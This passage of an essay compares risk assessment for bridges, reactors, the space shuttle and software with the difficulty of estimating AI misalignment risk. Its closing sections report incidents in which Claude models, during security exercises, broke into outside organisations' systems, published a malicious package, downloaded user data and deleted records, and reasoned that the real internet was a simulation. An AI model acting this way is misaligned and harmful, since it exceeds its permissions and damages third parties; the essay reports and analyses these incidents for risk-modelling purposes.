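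Over the next decade, the NRC and the industry added fires, earthquakes and human error to their models. In 1985 the NRC used PRAs when it decided to let the Indian Point plant, near New York City, keep operating. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using PRA alongside the older deterministic rules in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed.

### Setting a goal and reporting a range

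Rasmussen's team had declined to say what level of risk was acceptable because it thought a broader part of society should decide. The NRC addressed the question in its 1986 safety goals. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. The *Reactor Safety Study* reported that accidents killed about 1 American in 1,600 in 1969. At that rate, the first goal would allow a risk of about 1 in 1.6 million per year.

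The 0.1 per cent is a policy choice, like the target β for bridges. To check a plant against it directly, analysts would have to model weather, evacuation and the effects of radiation, so regulators often use core damage frequency instead. A common benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a PRA of five American plants that used 15 years of additional data and research. The NRC had arranged an outside peer review in 1989. The analysts found the plants somewhat safer than those in Rasmussen's study and paid much more attention to uncertainty. Siu and colleagues report that for most PRAs from the 1980s, the upper end of the uncertainty range is about ten or more times the lower end. NUREG-1150 also gives two sets of earthquake results because two groups of experts had produced different estimates of the hazard.

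Regulators can still make some decisions when the range is this wide. If a company wants to keep a pump out of service for longer, analysts calculate the core damage frequency with and without the change. The NRC regards an increase of 1 in a million per reactor-year as small. Both calculations use the same model, so many of its errors affect them equally and largely cancel. Bridge engineers used similar reasoning when they based the reliability target for new bridges on the calculated reliability of old ones.

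### Predicted and observed accidents

Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors, mostly made since 2008. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. The median matches Rasmussen's figure largely by coincidence, because the newer estimates include fires and earthquakes, which Rasmussen did not quantify in the same way.

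In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Several analysts then estimated accident rates by dividing the number of accidents worldwide by the number of reactor-years. The rates below use counts that Siu and colleagues list.

| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 11, including several at early or experimental reactors | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
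| 6: Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three Fukushima reactors | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 4: Chernobyl and three Fukushima reactors | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 3: the Fukushima reactors, among reactors with similar containments | 1,900 | 1 in 600 |
| 1: Three Mile Island, among American water-cooled reactors | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 |

The counts differ partly because analysts disagree about which accidents to include. Some count any serious damage to the fuel, while others count only accidents with the highest rating on the international scale, which leaves out Three Mile Island. Some leave out small early reactors such as Fermi 1 in Michigan, since nobody builds them any more.

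They also disagree about whether Fukushima was one accident or three. One tsunami disabled the safety systems of all three reactors, so counting them as independent repeats the mistake in the pump example. But three cores melted, and anyone estimating how many cores are likely to melt in future has reason to count them all. An analyst who counted Fukushima as one accident, for a total of three, arrived at about 1 in 5,000.

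How accidents are counted makes a large difference when testing the estimates against the record. If every reactor in the world had always had a core damage frequency of 1 in 20,000 per year, 15,400 reactor-years would have produced 0.8 accidents on average. The chance of six or more independent accidents would be about 2 in 10,000, and the chance of three or more, counting Fukushima as one, would be about 4 in 100. On either count, the world's reactors as a group have probably had a higher core damage frequency than the recent American estimates.

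Siu and colleagues reply that those estimates describe particular American plants as they are now, while simple division treats every reactor in history as identical. Even within the United States, calculated frequencies differ by more than a factor of ten between plants, and plants have made many changes since Three Mile Island. This is a fair objection to using the world average for an American plant. But every accident happens at a plant with some peculiarity, so a defender of PRA could use the same argument to discount almost any accident. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the two kinds of estimate should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

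The American record alone cannot show whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year is right. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is about 17 per cent, so Three Mile Island is consistent with the estimate, but it is also consistent with a rate several times higher.

Operating experience cannot test the estimates for the newest reactor designs. The manufacturer Westinghouse estimated that its AP1000 reactor would have roughly one core melt in two million years. Two million years is about 130 times the operating experience of all the world's power reactors up to Fukushima. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a page by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, cites the physicist M. V. Ramana's criticism of Westinghouse's estimate.

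### Measured inputs and expert judgment

The most reliable numbers in a PRA concern ordinary equipment. Plants have many similar pumps and valves and test them often, so failures are common enough to count. The NRC found that the failure rates used in PRAs were generally consistent with operating records, but that experts' early guesses about how often initiating events occur had been too high. Analysts now update both kinds of figure as new records come in.

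Analysts rely more on judgment for rarer events. Rasmussen's team had to estimate the probability that the main steel vessel of a commercial reactor would burst, which nobody had ever seen happen. Data on equipment in normal use may also be a poor guide to how it behaves in the heat and steam of an accident. Lewis's group defended expert judgment by pointing to horse racing, where the betting odds match the results remarkably well over time. But bettors see the results of thousands of races, while an expert who estimates the chance of a burst vessel may never find out whether the estimate was any good. The group advised extra caution in such cases.

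The published range usually reflects only uncertainty about the inputs, such as a pump's failure rate. It seldom covers the possibility that the model has the wrong structure, and it leaves out accidents nobody has thought of, because PRA can combine only the failures that analysts have identified. Early reactor studies considered only accidents at full power, on the assumption that a reactor that was shut down posed little risk. Around 1990 a French team tested that assumption and found that, under some conditions, the core damage frequency during shutdown and low-power operation was comparable to that at full power. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to adapt PRA to AI, where unidentified failures are also a difficulty.

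## What happens when engineers' failure models are wrong or disputed

Bridge designers, like reactor analysts, can omit a failure mode. The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington state opened in July 1940. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had also helped to design the Golden Gate Bridge. STRUCTURE magazine (2018) gives the design wind speed as 120 miles per hour, but the bridge collapsed that November in a 40-mile-per-hour wind, according to Live Science's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapses, forcing a complete rethink in structural engineering*.

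The force of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so a 40 mph wind pushes about a ninth as hard as a 120 mph wind. The bridge still had a very large margin against steady wind when it fell.

### A failure mode missing from the list

The federal government appointed three prominent engineers to investigate the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static, or steady, forces that designers usually considered, including wind. They attributed the collapse to "excessive oscillations caused by wind action" (quoted in Griggs, 2022, *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*).

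*Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by Washington State's transportation department, explains how the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. The deck had solid steel girders only 8 feet deep along its edges, and the main span was 72 times as long as the deck was wide. The deck rose and fell in the wind from the start, so the bridge was nicknamed Galloping Gertie. On the morning of the collapse, a band that held the north cable at mid-span slipped, and the deck began to twist as well. The twisting stirred the air into swirls, which pushed the deck the way it was already moving as the steel sprang back. The deck's own motion was then producing the forces that kept it twisting, which engineers call torsional flutter, and the twisting grew until the deck broke. Flutter usually takes a wind of around 100 miles per hour, but this deck resisted twisting so weakly that 40 was enough.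 Engineers still disagree about some of the details.

A safety margin covers uncertainty about the size of a known danger. Moisseiff could not know the strongest wind the bridge would face, so he allowed for a very strong one. An error of 10 or 20 miles per hour would have used up part of the margin without doing harm. But his calculation did not include flutter. A reliability index calculated for steady wind would have been high even on the morning the bridge collapsed. A stronger grade of steel would have raised the margin against steady wind, but it is no stiffer than ordinary steel, so the deck would have twisted just as easily.

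Other experts would probably not have caught the mistake, because Moisseiff's design followed the accepted theory of the time. The leading designers of the 1930s believed that heavy traffic and poor workmanship had brought down earlier suspension bridges, and that wind mattered little. David Steinman, one of those designers, said afterwards that "the entire profession shares in the responsibility". Two rival firms checking each other's work would have used the same theory and approved the same deck, since firms that share a failure model will all overlook any failure mode it leaves out.

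Earlier engineers had known about the danger. John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, to be stable against wind. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed more than a century of suspension bridge failures and concluded that the profession had forgotten the problem. The last major collapse had been in 1889, and few of the people designing such bridges in the 1930s would have remembered it.

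According to WSDOT, leading engineers who have studied Clark Eldridge's earlier design for the same crossing believe it would still be standing. Eldridge's design used trusses 25 feet deep to stiffen the deck and would have cost $11 million. Moisseiff's $6.4 million version relied on deflection theory, a more refined calculation that accounted for how a bridge's own weight helps to stiffen it, which seemed to make the deep trusses unnecessary. Designers at the time valued such trusses for limiting movement caused by traffic and temperature changes, so the extra steel would probably have protected the bridge against a danger that its designers hardly considered.

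The collapse soon changed the profession's failure model. Designers of later suspension bridges streamlined the deck, stiffened it against twisting, or did both, and the US government now requires wind-tunnel tests for any bridge it helps pay for.

### One agency with estimates a thousand times apart

The failure that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger was already on the engineers' list of possible failures. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two booster rockets, and all seven people aboard died. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. Engineers had known from earlier flights that gas was leaking past the O-rings and eroding them.

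The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

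Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines, which had worked properly on Challenger, would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

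Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test records. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more unexpected failure. Since an engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, that meant a failure rate of at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known faults that nobody had yet repaired.

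Booster rockets had a longer record. NASA's range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that a mature design might achieve 1 in 50, and a little below 1 in 100 with great care. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people. Because the shuttle did, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If they meant that it ought to be, they were treating their duty to make the shuttle safe as evidence that it was safe.

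NASA officials also misused the idea of a safety factor. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had to be cut a full radius deep before it failed, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, he wrote, because the designer did not expect the beam to crack at all. The shuttle's designers had not expected the rings to erode either. The damage varied from joint to joint and nobody knew why, so nobody could rule out three times as much on the next flight. NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements used to fit it were twice what it predicted.

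NASA used more than one definition of failure. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airliners, counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's engines, some people at NASA proposed to count only a blade that had broken completely, which would have meant that no engine had ever failed.

The flight record did not settle the dispute before Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79 per cent at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and almost 100 per cent at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. A manager could therefore see each safe return as support for the lower figure, although an engineer would also have expected a run of successes. The accident favoured the engineers' estimate, which gave a 22 per cent chance of at least one loss in 25 flights, compared with 1 in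 4,000 under the managers' estimate. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated their figure to keep government money coming, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. If they believed it, premise 2 of Zuckerberg's argument, that a company can tell how unsafe its system is, failed at NASA. NASA had every reason to want its astronauts back, and people there had a much better estimate, but those who approved the launches did not act on it.

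### Rival earthquake studies

Earthquake experts have had disputes almost as wide and have handled them better. In the mid-1980s, two studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains, meaning the yearly probability that the ground at each site would shake harder than a given amount. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, did the other. The US Geological Survey had prompted both by warning that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might happen elsewhere along the east coast.

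A National Research Council panel later reported that the two studies ranked the sites in about the same order of danger, but Livermore's figures were consistently higher. The mean hazards differed by orders of magnitude, while the medians were much closer. If four experts put the yearly probability of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100, the median is 1 in 100,000. The mean is about 200 times higher because the fifth expert's estimate makes up nearly all of the total.

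In 1987 researchers at Livermore traced the gap to differences in the two teams' inputs. The teams had assumed different minimum sizes for the earthquakes they counted and had used different models of how shaking spreads, and only Livermore had corrected for local ground conditions. This did not explain why competent scientists with similar data had chosen such different inputs. Livermore researchers later found that the underlying cause was how analysts had obtained the experts' opinions. Once they corrected for this, the remaining differences were small enough to count as agreement, given the other uncertainties.

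In 1993 the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find a better procedure. Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had served on Lewis's review of the *Reactor Safety Study*. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that many of the worst pitfalls in seismic hazard studies were procedural rather than technical. Although they did not expect experts to agree on the science, they wanted them to agree on a probability distribution that fairly represented the views of all informed scientists, including views the experts themselves rejected.

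Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, describe the most thorough version of the method. A small team chooses a panel of experts. Scientists may come to defend a model they favour, but the panel members evaluate the whole range of models. In discussion, listeners should be able to explain an argument back to the person who made it, whether or not they agree. Each panel member then gives a personal estimate and a separate estimate of what the wider scientific community believes. The team combines these and takes responsibility for the result. The committee also strongly recommended that outside reviewers follow the work as it proceeds.

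The method gives the team a principled way to weight extreme opinions. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale, meaning almost total destruction, would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five with equal votes, this opinion would count for a fifth of the result. If the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would hold it, the team can instead give it a weight of 1%.

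A regulator can set a design standard while scientists still disagree. US rules require the builder of a nuclear plant to address the uncertainty in earthquake estimates. In its first 15 years, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) guidance provided the framework for many studies, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

But the scientists in this dispute agreed that the danger was earthquake shaking, measured it in the same units and had much the same historical records, so they disagreed mainly about how often it would occur. The method also reproduces any error that the whole community makes. If someone had asked a panel of suspension bridge designers in 1938 how their colleagues rated the danger of flutter, they would probably have said close to zero.

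### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, experts cannot establish a failure rate even by testing the finished product. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined programs whose failure could kill people, such as those that control an aircraft in flight. Designers of such systems typically aim for a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

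Software faults are present from the start, unlike the wear that makes a pump fail, and each stays hidden until the program receives an input that triggers it. Testers can therefore estimate how often a program fails by running it on realistic inputs and waiting for failures. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is 1 in a billion, the average wait for one failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to about 114 years, and a single failure would still be too little evidence for a good estimate.

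Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts, one of which is to measure how quickly a program improves as testers remove its bugs, then extrapolate. An experimental program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after testers removed one bug, and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once they had removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

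The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the computer use the majority answer. If each version fails on 1 input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes, much as one maintenance crew can disable two pumps. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each and found far more shared failures than expected from independent failures.

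Such a test can show that versions fail together when shared failures are common, but not that shared failures are rare enough. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. After 100 years of testing, the chance that nobody had seen a shared failure would still be above 90 per cent. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

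Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that science can justify only fairly modest claims about how reliable a program is. Butler and Finelli accept an exception for a program that receives only one input a month, which testers could check in about 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. But he doubts that measurement is practical in every case, so he does not expect standards to require it.

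Butler and Finelli saw two alternatives, accepting a lower reliability target or no longer trying to prove the target by experiment, and liked neither. Aviation regulators have taken the second for software. They accept a standard called DO-178C, which sets no failure rate for a program. Instead, developers place each program in one of five levels according to the harm a fault could do. At the highest level, they must trace the code back to written requirements, have much of the work checked by people who didn't do it, and show that their tests exercise every condition in the program's decisions.

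NASA did something similar with the shuttle's flight software, which Feynman praised highly even though he criticised the boosters. A separate group tested the programs as if it were a suspicious customer, and any error it found led to a careful inquiry into its cause. The group had found only about six such errors in all the programming for the shuttle. Nobody could estimate the software's reliability to within a factor of ten, but the engineers agreed on what they had to do before it flew. Even so, some managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests.

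### Safety factors without probabilities

Aviation's rules for software suggest that engineers can take precautions without an agreed probability. Doorn and Hansson (2011) go further in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, arguing that safety factors are indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. They write that PRA is useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but that in most applications it cannot give an objective probability of failure.

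*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists five things a safety factor is meant to cover: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, errors in the theory of how a failure happens, unknown failure mechanisms, and human mistakes. Engineers can often describe the first two with probability distributions, at least away from the tails. The other three are mostly errors in the engineers' own theory or in how they apply it, and Hansson doubts that any calculation can accurately adjust for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

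Hansson illustrates this with an imaginary ship. A probabilistic analysis shows that the ship is almost unsinkable, and that lifeboats would therefore cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save. Hansson argues that a good engineer would install them anyway because the analysis may be mistaken. The Titanic's builders divided its hull into 16 compartments, and it could float with four of them flooded. Because people believed the ship could not sink, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

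Toxicologists use safety factors with even less theory, as *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) explains. They can set a limit without knowing how a chemical causes harm or how likely the harm is. They find the highest dose that does no observable harm to animals, then commonly divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people becomes 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

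These examples show that builders can set a margin without first agreeing on probabilities, and that a margin can work without a complete list of failure modes. Eldridge's deep trusses, for example, would very likely have prevented a type of failure that his profession had forgotten.

But a safety factor has to multiply or divide a quantity. The toxicologists need a dose they can measure and a harm they can recognise, and they have to assume a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one. Moisseiff's large allowance for steady wind failed because flutter depended on a different quantity, the deck's resistance to twisting. A margin protects against an unlisted failure only if that failure depends on the same quantity, and builders cannot know in advance whether it will. Hansson himself notes that engineers typically choose a safety factor for one mechanism, such as metal fatigue.

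Lifeboats depend much less on the cause of the accident, since they are useful whether the ship hits an iceberg or another ship, as long as it sinks slowly enough for people to board them. The builder still needs to know roughly how the disaster will end, and that the lifeboats will not fail for the same reason as the hull. So Doorn and Hansson's objection means that builders don't have to agree on probabilities, but they still need to know what to measure, or at least what kind of harm to prepare for.

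### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the doubt that Hansson describes. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only the probability of X if A is true, which is written P(X | A). The probability that people actually care about is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

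Suppose that engineers calculate a failure risk of 1 in a million. They allow a 1 per cent chance that their model is wrong, and if it is wrong, they put the risk of failure at 1 per cent. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101, or about 1 in 10,000.

The total is about 100 times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the engineers added enough steel to bring the calculated risk down to 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 10,000. If they instead had the model checked and this cut the chance of an error to 0.1 per cent, the total would fall to about 1 in 90,000.

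An error rate of 1 per cent is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They divide errors into faulty theories, faulty models and faulty calculations. Their example of a faulty model is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers understood the theory well and knew that the stakes were high, but they predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

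Ord and colleagues also discuss a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had calculated that each year it had less than a 2 in a billion chance of creating a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk they reported. The accelerator had been running for five years when two other researchers found a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion.

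That outcome suggests the objection that an error could just as easily mean the risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that nobody can rule out error completely, so no safety argument would be good enough. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments help, because one may rule out a disaster that another has missed. Physicists defending a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, gave three separate reasons why any black holes it produced would be harmless.

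The formula has an acknowledged practical weakness, which is that hardly anyone can say how likely a disaster is if the model is wrong. Suppose a second engineer accepts the same calculation and the same 1 per cent chance of error, but believes that even with a faulty model the risk of failure would be only 1 in 10,000. The total risk is then 1 in 500,000, about 50 times lower than the first engineer's estimate. The engineers disagree only about the risk if the model is wrong, and neither has any measurements of that risk to show the other.

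A long record of similar structures reduces this problem, because it includes every failure, whether or not anybody predicted it. About 30,000 years of combined service without a failure would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a total risk of failure, including the risk from errors in the model, above 1 in 10,000 per year. A country with 600,000 bridges accumulates that much service in less than three weeks. But engineers could learn little about the bridge at Tacoma from ordinary bridges, since nobody had ever built a suspension bridge so narrow for its length.

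## Why misalignment has no comparable failure model

Engineers who assess bridges and reactors have a list of failure modes with their causes and likelihoods, some idea of which failures tend to happen together, and operating conditions steady enough for old measurements to stay useful. Misalignment researchers have pieces of each, many of them only since the summer of 2026, but not enough to produce an estimate that anyone could check.

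### What the system should do

Nobody can list the ways a system fails without first saying what it should do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, argues that AI differs from other engineering in this respect. His former colleagues, who built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere, knew what each part had to do in every situation they cared about. For example, a sensor had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift within stated limits, as long as its surroundings stayed within a specified range.

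Byrnes then imagines an AI system that could found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have given Bezos a specification that covered cloud computing, because Amazon and others had not yet invented that business. The AI system would be valuable because it could handle unforeseen situations, so nobody could specify in advance what it should do in them.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment when Byrnes was writing, takes the opposite view. He thinks it is a foolish mistake for people who worry about an AI catastrophe to neglect detailed specifications, and has suggested one of about 300 pages. Current practice gives his view some support. Much of the safety work on products such as ChatGPT consists of writing a document that sets out how the model should respond to, say, requests for medical advice or help with a weapon, and the document grows as the models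 improve. A specification could also cover only what a system must not do, such as break the law.

Byrnes replies that writing "don't break the law" is the easy part. Engineers also need to understand a system well enough to know that it will obey in conditions they cannot test, and nobody understands AI that well. A car that works 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track may still be useless at speed in cold rain. Byrnes still considers engineering methods the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time. He expects the eventual specification to describe an AI system's motives or disposition, which nobody yet knows how to specify.

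### A list that stays open

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to apply the reactor method to AI, though they accept that fault trees do not transfer directly. An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, find out how often each fails, and combine the figures, but a neural network has no such parts with their own failure rates. They compare analysing one to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

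Wisakanto and colleagues offer a five-level taxonomy in place of a parts list. The top level has four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do (internet access, for example), and where in society or nature the harm would occur. Assessors work down from these to particular hazards. For each item, they imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They assess harm from a system that does its task badly separately from harm from one that competently does something nobody wanted. Wisakanto and colleagues consider the competent kind harder to predict, because most tests look for mistakes.

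Assessors then trace paths from the system to the harm and back again, much as reactor analysts use event trees and fault trees. This makes the search more orderly but not exhaustive. Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can enumerate every way AI could cause harm, and they offer the lowest-level hazards as examples for assessors to add to. They deliberately favour breadth because they think a mediocre answer to the right question is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

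Jackson and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, see the open-ended list of possible failures as a basic difference between AI and older industries. In nuclear power and aerospace, they write, analysts can specify the failure modes and put bounds on them, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in settings without fixed limits. Computer security at least has MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attackers' known methods. There is no equivalent for loss of control over an AI system, so two teams could model different failures and be unable to tell which had left out more. The workshop's participants thought that many current estimates may be lower bounds, since they cover only the scenarios the modellers chose.

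The comparison with reactor safety slightly overstates how thorough reactor analysts were, since they overlooked accidents during shutdown until about 1990. But they could add those accidents to their existing model of pumps, valves and operators.

### What the estimates contain and how to check them

The method of Wisakanto and colleagues produces bands instead of exact probabilities. For each hazard, assessors choose one order of magnitude for likelihood and another for severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a "report card" for the system.

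Jackson and colleagues compare two other methods. In the first, analysts divide a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps, start from historical data, and ask experts how much AI changes the frequency of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They then simulate the scenario many times to estimate a range for the expected yearly damage. In the second, they link the main variables in a network and calculate the probability that a threat will cross a limit at which, for instance, a company would have to pause a release. Researchers have developed both methods mainly for misuse of AI, where past crimes provide a baseline, but there is hardly any baseline for misalignment.

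Reactor analysts could compare their pump data with test records and their overall risk estimates with accidents worldwide. AI risk models describe catastrophes that have not happened. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show such a model is valid without observing the outcomes it is meant to prevent.

They suggest partial checks. Analysts can vary an uncertain input and see whether the answer changes, or see whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. Analysts can also test one step by experiment, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novices with a hacking task. Another check would be to have two teams assess the same AI system and compare their report cards.

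A few years without a disaster would not settle a disagreement between the two teams, just as 24 safe shuttle flights did not settle the dispute between NASA's engineers and managers. The developer would replace the system long before enough evidence accumulated.

### Four break-ins without a single cause

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. In September it published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident from January. All four happened in exercises from the same outside supplier, in which a model has to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access.

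In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an outside system and stopped after identifying the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times in all to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software kept it running, and it broke into a third party's machine.

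The set-up mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there. Anthropic identified two patterns, which it calls recklessness and biased reasoning. In biased reasoning, a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. To look for causes, Anthropic's researchers replayed moments from the incidents with one detail changed. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of the unaltered replays. When the researchers inserted a record showing that the company had existed for years, the figure was 67 per cent. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A more forceful instruction cut it to zero.

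Mythos 5, by contrast, kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, and stronger hints that the internet was real did little to change its behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. The two break-ins therefore needed different remedies, even though they look much alike in an incident log.

Anthropic searched its training process for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but one likely contributor. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on some impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting that it could not complete them. The other had not, and staff found it more pleasant to use. This second version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs of earlier models, so Anthropic released it.

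Anthropic's researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such practice. The copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks leaving the practice out was a mistake. Knowing this helps a developer build a better model, much as knowing that a deeper truss stiffens a deck helps a bridge designer, but the developer can't use it to work out how often the better model will fail.

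The replays also bear on the dispute between Byrnes and Achiam. None of the original instructions said which systems the model was allowed to attack, and Opus 4.7 stopped once it had a clear prohibition, as Achiam might expect. But the people who wrote the exercises did not know they needed a prohibition, which illustrates Byrnes's point about situations nobody foresees.

### Rates and their denominators

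After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from ordinary testing and training. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, ran it 150 times, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. The results give several possible failure rates.

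| What counts as one trial | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any transcript in the wide search | 4 incidents in 481 million | about 1 in 120 million |
| A test run with possible internet access, in the July search | 3 incidents in 141,006 | about 1 in 47,000 |
| The simulated exercise, Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 per cent of runs | about 1 in 8 |
| The simulated exercise, Claude Opus 5 | 31 per cent of runs | about 1 in 3 |
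| The simulated exercise, Claude Mythos 5 | 82 per cent of runs | about 4 in 5 |

None of these figures is Claude's failure rate. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no opportunity to break into anything. In the simulated exercise, another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic warns that the percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Anthropic also does not know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions occur together in real use.

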